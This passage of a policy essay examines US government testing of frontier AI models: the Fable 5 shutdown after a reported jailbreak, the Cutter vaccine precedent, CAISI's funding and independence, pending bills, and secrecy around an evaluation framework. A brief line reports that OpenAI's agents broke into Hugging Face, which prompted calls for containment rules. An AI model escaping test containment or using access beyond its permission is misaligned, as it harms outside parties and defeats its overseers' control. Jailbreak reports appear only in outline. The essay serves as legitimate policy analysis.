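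| Step | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | None published | "Mythos-like" capability, with no public definition |
| Decision-maker | Lutnick, on the president's direction | Two White House offices, with Lutnick also involved |
| Deadline | 90 minutes for the company, by one account; none for the government | None published |
| Measure | Licence for every foreign user, in effect a worldwide shutdown | Limited release for about two weeks |
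| Appeal | To the department that gave the order | None, since the request was formally voluntary |

The second decision did much less damage, mainly because officials acted before launch and asked for something milder. CAISI also seems to have played a larger role in it. But other developers could learn little from either case about what would get their own models stopped.

### The Cutter incident

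In 1954 a government tester's warning had too little effect, with far worse consequences. Bernice Eddy, a virologist at the National Institutes of Health, was checking early batches of Jonas Salk's polio vaccine, which was supposed to contain only killed virus. Some batches from Cutter Laboratories, a California firm, paralysed the monkeys she tested them on. According to the usual account, told in the physician Paul Offit's history of the incident, she reported this to her superiors, but the warning never reached the committee that advised on licensing.

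On 12 April 1955 scientists announced that a polio vaccine had succeeded in a large trial. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* reports that the government, under political pressure, licensed it within a day and that manufacturers distributed it widely within two weeks. Cutter's vaccine was off the market by 27 April, after polio cases rose sharply.

By then about 120,000 children had received vaccine containing live virus. *Vaccine Hesitancy* puts the toll at 70,000 mild cases of polio, 200 people permanently disabled and 10 dead. Some other histories put the mild cases nearer 40,000 but give similar figures for paralysis and deaths.

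The Swedish virologist Sven Gard had also warned about the vaccine, presenting research that showed Salk's method of killing the virus was ineffective, but Salk did not change it. Acting on Eddy's warning might not have prevented every case, because she had tested early batches and Cutter sold later ones. In *The Cutter Incident*, a review of Offit's book, Treanor (2006) stresses that the outbreak had several causes, including a procedure that the manufacturers did not fully understand. But Eddy's result was a good reason to hold back Cutter's vaccine until someone had found out what was wrong.

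Supporters of in-house testing can also cite the Cutter case. Regulators could not check every batch and relied on the manufacturers' own tests, which Cutter's vaccine had passed. Later in 1955 the government turned Eddy's small laboratory into a larger division with more staff, having concluded that it needed more testers and better ways to hear from them.

Officials did too little after their own tester's warning in 1955 and may have done too much after a company's warning in 2026. In both cases, the decision-maker was not required to hear from the government's testers first. A government can therefore have good testers and still lack effective oversight. It would help to require that the testers' written finding reach the decision-maker and that the decision-maker answer it in writing. This would take very little work, though in an emergency officials might need to act first and write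 afterwards.

### Deciding without testers

An official with no testers still has some evidence. In June the administration had Amazon's report, Anthropic's assurances and the NSA's opinion. Amazon was a fairly credible source because it had invested in Anthropic and stood to lose from the warning. But it also sells its own AI models. An official can weigh such interests without knowing much about AI.

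Judging what a report proves is harder. Amazon had shown that its technique worked, but not that it gave attackers anything new. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", while Anthropic called it minor because other public models could do the same. Anthropic had made that comparison by the evening of the order, which suggests that a competent government team could have made it within a day or so. Security experts also wrote to the administration that other leading models had the same weakness, but only after the order.

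A made-up example shows what such a test might be worth. Suppose a jailbreak has a 10 percent chance of being serious, and a serious one does $500 million of harm each day the model stays on sale. Shutting the model down for 20 days costs $500 million, or $25 million a day. A one-day test can determine whether the jailbreak is serious.

| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Leave the model on sale for 20 days | $1,000 million |
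| Shut it down for 20 days | $500 million |
| Leave it on sale, test for a day, then shut it down for 20 days if the jailbreak is serious | $100 million |
| Pause it, test for a day, then shut it down for 20 more days if the jailbreak is serious | $75 million |

The last figure is the $25 million pause plus a 10 percent chance of a $500 million shutdown. Without a test, ordering the shutdown is the better of two bad choices, but testing first avoids most of the cost on average. The test saves nothing if officials would order the shutdown whatever the testers found, and it saves less if it takes weeks or often gives the wrong answer.

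Stronger testers could therefore have improved the Fable decision, but it is less clear that they would have. CAISI already employed people who could have compared the models. One person familiar with the government's thinking told Politico that the crux was Anthropic's "lack of seriousness", and a test result would not have resolved that complaint. Still, a larger and better-known testing office might have had someone on the Friday calls to point out that the comparison was missing.

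The order took about a day, so testers could hardly have sped it up. They might have shortened the 18 days before the government lifted it if they had told Anthropic at the start which test its repair had to pass. OpenAI was delayed at least partly because the government was still building its framework for testing new models. A bigger team could have run more of those tests at once, but it would still have had to wait for someone to say what counted as passing.

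### A legal basis, more money or a new home for CAISI

The AI Security and Innovation Act, which would write CAISI's role into law, might protect the office from a hostile administration but would not give it more influence. Officials could still ignore its findings, as Transformer believes they did in June. Congress could partly fix this by requiring the Commerce secretary to obtain CAISI's assessment before restricting a model.

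More money would let CAISI test more models in greater depth. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a paper for the think tank Third Way, calls for at least $100 million a year and notes that the America First Policy Institute, which is close to President Trump, has asked for the same. In June, members of the House science committee tried to authorise an amount closer to that figure, but a procedural rule barred them from exceeding the ceiling set by the appropriations committee, currently $20 million.

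Lack of money may explain why CAISI had less to offer than AISI, but not why it had so little say over Fable, which it had already tested. Anthropic has promised the government computing power for testing and staff to work beside government evaluators. That would help a poorly funded agency but make it depend on a company whose models it has to judge.

Some legislators want to move CAISI. The bill calls for a study of moving it out of NIST, either to another part of the Commerce Department or into its own agency within the department. Others have discussed moving it to the Energy, State or War departments. Commerce exists mainly to promote economic growth, which can conflict with holding back a profitable product. The Energy Department has supercomputers and long experience with classified work.

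The June order is weak evidence for moving CAISI, which was already in the department that issued the order and still had little say in the decision. A move to the War Department would also put the people testing Anthropic's models under an organisation that was fighting the company in court. Any move would take up staff time in an office that has lost two leaders in a year.

### Compulsory vetting

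A more ambitious remedy is to require every frontier model to pass an official review before release. Sexton argues that the United States already does this for cars, medicines and nuclear technology, and that developers can leave a voluntary scheme at any time. He wants decisions to be reversible and time-limited, and the reasons for them to be made public as far as possible.

Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts". The administration does not want compulsory vetting. The White House says the June executive order rules out mandatory licensing, and Kessler told Congress that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

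Sexton describes two ways to turn a test result into a decision. CAISI could decide which models are safe to release, and it would have fairly easy access to classified information. But government reviews can take years, and a president could use the power to punish a company for reasons unrelated to safety. Alternatively, the government could license private auditors, known as independent verification organisations. They might move faster and be harder for the White House to direct, but the developers would pay them, and getting classified information would be more cumbersome.

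Deadlines are a problem for either method. Anthropic and OpenAI released at least five new models in September 2026. If each had needed a 30-day review by its own team, the agency would have needed about five teams at once. The law would also have to specify what happens when the agency runs out of time. If the model can go on sale anyway, an understaffed agency will let through models it has not properly examined. If the model has to wait, the agency will hold up safe products, and companies will lobby to weaken the law. Compulsory vetting therefore makes testing capacity more important, whether the testers work for the government or for licensed auditors.

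### The bills in December 2026

The Great American AI Act, a draft released in June by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, combined many of these ideas. It would also have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026). Most Democrats thought the override was too broad, which left the draft with almost no chance of passing in this Congress. Its sponsors turned to passing parts of it separately.

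The House science committee approved one of the separate bills, the AI Security and Innovation Act, on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

Obernolte and Trahan introduced another bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would require a licensed auditor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk to tell the Commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. The bill therefore sets a threshold, names a decision-maker and gives the auditor a deadline. But Sexton points out that it would not require anyone to judge, before release, whether a model should reach the public. The secretary would also need someone who could tell whether the auditor was right.

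In August, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted the FRONTIER Act to include rules on containing models during tests. He hoped a committee would take up the bill in September, according to Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026).

Neither bill appears to have become law by early December. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

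## Answering to the public for the tests

When the Commerce Department forced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market, it cut off customers around the world, most of whom cannot vote in American elections. Anthropic's decision to release the models had also affected people who had no say in it, because patients who have never heard of a model can be harmed when criminals use it to attack their hospital. Some supporters of government testing therefore argue that if a decision puts everyone at risk, the checks behind it should come from a body that the public can question, under leaders whom voters can replace. Rishi Sunak made this argument in 2023 when he said that only states had the legitimacy to keep their people safe.

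### Legitimacy and accuracy

The argument from legitimacy is that testers should answer to the public, even if government tests are no more accurate than private ones. Trajectory Labs got further than most testers in breaking Fable's safeguards, but voters cannot remove its managers, and it has no general duty to explain itself to the public. A government office that answers to Parliament may still run bad tests. Showing that private testers are just as skilled therefore answers the argument from accuracy but not the one from legitimacy.

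Political scientists distinguish several kinds of legitimacy, which helps show what a government office would have to do to earn it. Fritz Scharpf (1999), in *Governing in Europe*, separated "input" legitimacy, which comes from citizens' participation in decisions, from "output" legitimacy, which comes from policies that solve citizens' problems. Vivien Schmidt (2013), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added "throughput" legitimacy, which depends on whether officials are competent, open, accountable and willing to listen to the people affected as they turn input into policy. She argued that good procedure can't make up for a lack of participation or results, but that bad procedure can cast doubt on both.

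For AI tests, participation means that elected legislators decide who does the testing and which dangers count. Fair procedure means, among other things, that developers know the rules and can challenge a finding. Good results mean that the tests are accurate enough to catch dangerous models and let harmless ones through.

Employing testers in government guarantees none of the three. For example, no statute sets out CAISI's duties, so Congress has had little say in them beyond the budget. A contractor can gain some legitimacy if a legislature passes a law on testing and a regulator chooses the contractor and publishes its report. The AI Office's contractors work under a law of this kind. The argument from legitimacy is therefore a stronger reason to have officials who understand the tests than to have officials run every test. Without anyone to explain a contractor's report, a minister questioned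 about it can only repeat what it says.

### Whom people want to do the testing

Surveys suggest that people want governments to have power over AI companies but do not necessarily want government staff to run the tests. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, surveyed just over 3,100 American adults in April and May 2025. Eighty percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. Asked who should test the safety of AI systems, 72 percent chose independent experts, about half chose the government and fewer than 40 percent chose the companies. People could choose more than one answer, so many who chose independent experts may have wanted government testers as well.

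The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 British residents in late 2024 and published the results in March 2025. Seventy-two percent said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 percent two years earlier. Eighty-eight percent thought it important that "government or regulators" could stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm. That question grouped government with regulators, so the results cannot show which people trusted more. It was also about the power to stop a product, which a regulator could use by relying on somebody else's test.

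Americans don't seem to trust their government much more than they trust AI companies. In an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults, 62 percent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59 percent had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly.

All three surveys came before the hacking incidents and White House interventions of 2026, so opinions may have changed. Respondents were not told that some tests need secret information, and knowing this might have made them more favorable to government testers. Critics of in-house testing can still fairly cite the Gallup result. But the phrase "independent experts" could describe a panel of professors, METR, or government scientists whom ministers cannot overrule, so the survey supports independence more clearly than it supports private testing.

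### A framework that only the companies have read

Executive Order 14409 classified the government's benchmark for hacking ability, but not the voluntary framework for early access to models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft of the framework before officials finished it at the start of August (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the administration would give details only to participating companies. An official conceded that the framework was unclassified but told reporters "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (quoted in Protect Democracy's *Complaint*, 2026).

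It makes sense to keep the benchmark secret, because developers could train a model to do well or badly on questions they had seen. Whether to keep the exact threshold secret is harder to decide. A developer that knew it could aim just below it, but one that doesn't know it can't tell when the government will want its model. Neither reason for secrecy applies to most of what a framework would normally contain, such as who reviews a model, how long they have and how a company can object.

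Groups that usually disagree about regulation united against the secrecy. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that the public would not learn the criteria, which companies were involved or the reasoning behind any outcome. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that critics warned the government might be quietly deciding which companies got a head start. More than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, according to Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*. In a letter that Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) helped to lead, they welcomed the administration's efforts on AI safety but said the review process had to be public.

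On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a non-profit group that campaigns against authoritarian government, asked four agencies for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. It sued on 1 September. CBS News (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. Days later the government released 132 pages, nearly all of them blanked out. They showed little except that two senior White House technology officials had taken part in the discussions, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The two sides reached an agreement that month, but around the end of October the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

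Protect Democracy argued in its complaint that Congress cannot oversee a programme whose terms it has not seen, and that courts cannot review actions they cannot identify. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon supports the second point. The company could challenge the supply chain label because it was a formal decision, and in August a federal court ruled against the label, though a related case was still pending. A developer delayed an extra month by an unpublished rule would find it much harder to sue.

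The administration's defenders say it needs flexibility because formal rules could soon be out of date. That is a sensible reason not to write a particular test into law, but the government could publish a flexible framework and revise it. A better defence is that the framework is voluntary, so a company that dislikes the terms can refuse. But the public has no such choice, and it has to live with the consequences if the review misses something. The classified benchmark may be excellent, but even if the framework did well on results, it would still do badly on procedure, and people outside the process would have no way to check the results.

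### What CAISI may publish

Before the framework existed, the White House had begun to limit what CAISI told the public. On 5 May the centre announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would give it early access to their models. A few days later it deleted the announcement because the White House said it would conflict with the coming executive order, according to Gold's August CNN report, *It feels like early COVID*. Officials also told the centre to stop communicating with the public and, for a time, kept it out of meetings with other agencies.

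In June officials told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing The Wall Street Journal, named the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, as one of the officials responsible. Officials were growing more worried at the time that people could use advanced models for hacking or biological weapons. That worry is a reason to remove dangerous details from a report, but it does not explain why the centre could not publish a summary.

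The pause was only partial. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report on a Chinese model, is dated 8 July. On 23 July the British and American testers released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), about another Chinese model. The centre has since posted an item on a third, GLM-5.3, and is taking public comments until February 2027 on draft guidance for measuring uplift. ABC News therefore went too far when it said in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

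But all three of those models are Chinese. The GLM-5.2 report includes American models for comparison. On ExploitBench, for instance, Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.2 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent. Americans can read their government's detailed account of a Chinese model's weaknesses, but they have no equivalent account of Fable 5, which the government took off the market. The government may be protecting secrets that American companies shared with it or sparing those companies embarrassment. Outsiders cannot tell which, so even the accurate reports look less neutral.

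Members of both parties have backed the centre. In June Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to the administration to support more research by CAISI. In August Khanna (2026), a Democratic member of the House, asked the Commerce Department to justify the blocked reports and the deleted announcement by 1 September. He also complained that the centre was refusing to publish findings on how Chinese models manipulate content. The GLM-5.2 report has no section on that subject. A letter from one member cannot force a department to answer, but a committee can issue a subpoena with majority support.

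The centre may also be getting closer to the White House. In October a Commerce Department official said that about six months earlier Secretary Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, to help manage it, according to a report relayed by Reuters. The three senior officials due to move to the White House were to report to the two men. Some people told ABC News that this closeness could bring the testers more prominence and money. It might also have got them onto the calls about Fable in June. The testers may find it easier to advise the president but harder to contradict him in public, since one of their new managers had helped to stop their reports.

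### Why Britain publishes

The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) explains why the government published the accompanying report, AISI's summary of two years of testing. The government wanted to improve public understanding, encourage responsible debate, build trust, and give government, industry and researchers the same evidence. The factsheet is partly publicity, since it also praises AISI's "world-leading" work and calls the report proof of the government's commitment to responsible AI.

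AISI's report on its own hacking incident is better evidence of openness, because it was embarrassing. The institute published an account and a full technical report a week after it discovered the problem. Readers could learn how many runs had gone wrong and which of the institute's decisions had contributed, and other testers could check whether they were making the same mistakes.

Publication also matters to countries with no testers. An official in a small country can read that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in AISI's simulated company network, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5. According to the same report, these findings are preliminary and the network has no active defenders. The official can learn this without running any tests, but depends on two foreign governments' willingness to keep publishing.

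AISI keeps much of its work private, and its openness may not be secure. It is part of a government department, so a minister who wanted to stop its reports could probably do so, much as American officials did. British practice is now more open than American, but that depends largely on the choices of the people in charge.

### State testing in the service of the state

The most serious objection to state testers is that they may protect the government instead of the public. China is the clearest example, because its officials already test chatbots before the public can use them. Under rules in force since August 2023, public chatbots must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that encourages overthrowing the state. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that officials from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, were putting batches of questions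 to models from companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance, many of them about politically sensitive subjects or President Xi Jinping. An employee of one company said that a team of officials had come to its office to carry out the audit. The company failed the first time, without a clear explanation, and had to ask other companies what might be wrong. It passed on the second attempt, but the process took months.

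A technical standard from early 2024 sets out how companies should first test their own models. They need at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, including discrimination, privacy violations and political offences. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a sample it should answer. The second requirement stops a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses to discuss politics at all.

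Much of this is good testing practice. Companies have to measure both kinds of error and keep their question banks up to date, and the regulator adds its own questions and can keep a product off the market. China has published detailed criteria for its tests, while the White House has not published its framework. A country can have capable official testers, legal access and some transparency, and still use them to control what people read. Chinese citizens did not choose the government that sets the questions, and newspapers and courts cannot freely challenge it. If most users were content, officials might claim that good results make the system legitimate, but it is hard to know whether people are content with a system that suppresses criticism.

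The Chinese case does not show that testing for hacking or weapons will lead to censorship in a democracy. People of all political views have reason to want to know whether a model can shut down a power station, and they can largely agree on what would count as evidence, but they are much less likely to agree on which political answers are wrong. The risk of censorship grows when a government also treats a model's opinions as a danger. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met a standard of "ideological neutrality". The order does not restrict what the public may use, but officials still have to decide what neutral means.

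A government can also put pressure on officials who measure honestly, without changing what they measure. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics after it published weak employment figures. He said, without evidence, that the bureau had rigged them. An official who measures AI models could face similar pressure after reporting a bad result for a favoured company, or a good result for one the president dislikes. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the administration has already retaliated against AI companies over limits on how it could use their technology.

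Abolishing state testers would not remove this danger. Officials ordered the Fable shutdown with little visible input from CAISI, using a power that predates the centre. A government that wants to punish a company mostly needs the power to block its products, and a published test might make that harder to justify. If CAISI had reported in June that other public models could write the same exploit code, the administration would have had to explain why it was singling out Anthropic. Letting testers publish therefore makes abuse harder, while having them report only in private can make abuse look scientific.

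### What would make state testers answerable

Legislation should list the dangers that testers may examine. Legislators could name weapons, hacking and loss of human control, for example, and leave the choice of tests to specialists. A minister who wanted to add political content would need a vote in the legislature. In a democracy, that would at least force an open debate, though Chinese law shows that a statute gives no protection where the legislature does not represent the public.

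Testers can publish their methods without giving away their questions. The GLM-5.2 report is a good example. It describes four private benchmarks without releasing them, and it names the version of the model that CAISI ran and the hardware it used. It also discloses that CAISI used a prompt from the developer for the mathematics tests, and that scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. CAISI checked its set-up by reproducing two of the developer's own results. According to NIST, CAISI committed to a set of benchmarks in advance for its earlier evaluation of another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4, so that it could not pick the ones that gave the result it wanted. Critics can use details like these to find mistakes without seeing the questions.

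Writing such reports takes time, but probably not enough to justify silence. CAISI has about 30 staff, according to the CNN report. If each public report took two people a month, ten reports a year would cost

10 × 2 = 20 person-months,

or a little under 6 percent of the centre's time.

Protecting testers' independence is harder, but British official statistics offer one method. Under a 2007 law, the authority responsible for them answers to Parliament rather than to a minister, and statisticians announce publication dates in advance. A minister who wanted to hide a bad figure would have to block a release that had already been announced. An AI testing body could similarly promise to publish a summary within, say, 60 days of each model's release, after removing dangerous details. Fixed terms for its leaders would also help, but they can be cut short. The US president dismissed the head of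 the Bureau of Labor Statistics less than two years into her four-year term.

Some findings are too dangerous to publish, and for these the legislature can stand in for the public. Testers could give a legislative committee a secret version of each report when they give it to ministers, so that ministers could not keep bad news from legislators. The United States and Britain already have committees that examine the work of intelligence agencies in private. But committee members would need advisers who understand AI tests to explain the reports to them.

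Outside review can catch errors that testers and legislators miss. Scientists with security clearance could examine the classified American benchmark every year and publish a judgement on whether it measures what it should, without revealing the questions. In a related proposal, the Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish the qualifications for "trusted partners", the organisations that get powerful models before the public does. A hospital or a small software company could then see why it was left out, and journalists could check whether the government had favoured its friends.

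Some secrecy will remain, and officials should have to justify each item they withhold. They could state who made the decision, what harm release might cause and when they will review the decision. They could easily do this for test questions still in use. The White House has acknowledged that the text of the American framework is not classified, so it would have to give some other reason for withholding it.

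A regulator with no testers of its own could adopt nearly all of these measures. It could publish its contracts and its contractors' methods, commit itself to release dates and send reports to the legislature. But it would struggle to respond when a developer publicly disputed a finding or a committee asked why it had given one test more weight than another. The contractor could answer for the regulator, but legislators would then be questioning a private firm about a public decision. To answer for itself, the regulator would need at least a few officials who knew the tests well enough to defend them or admit errors.
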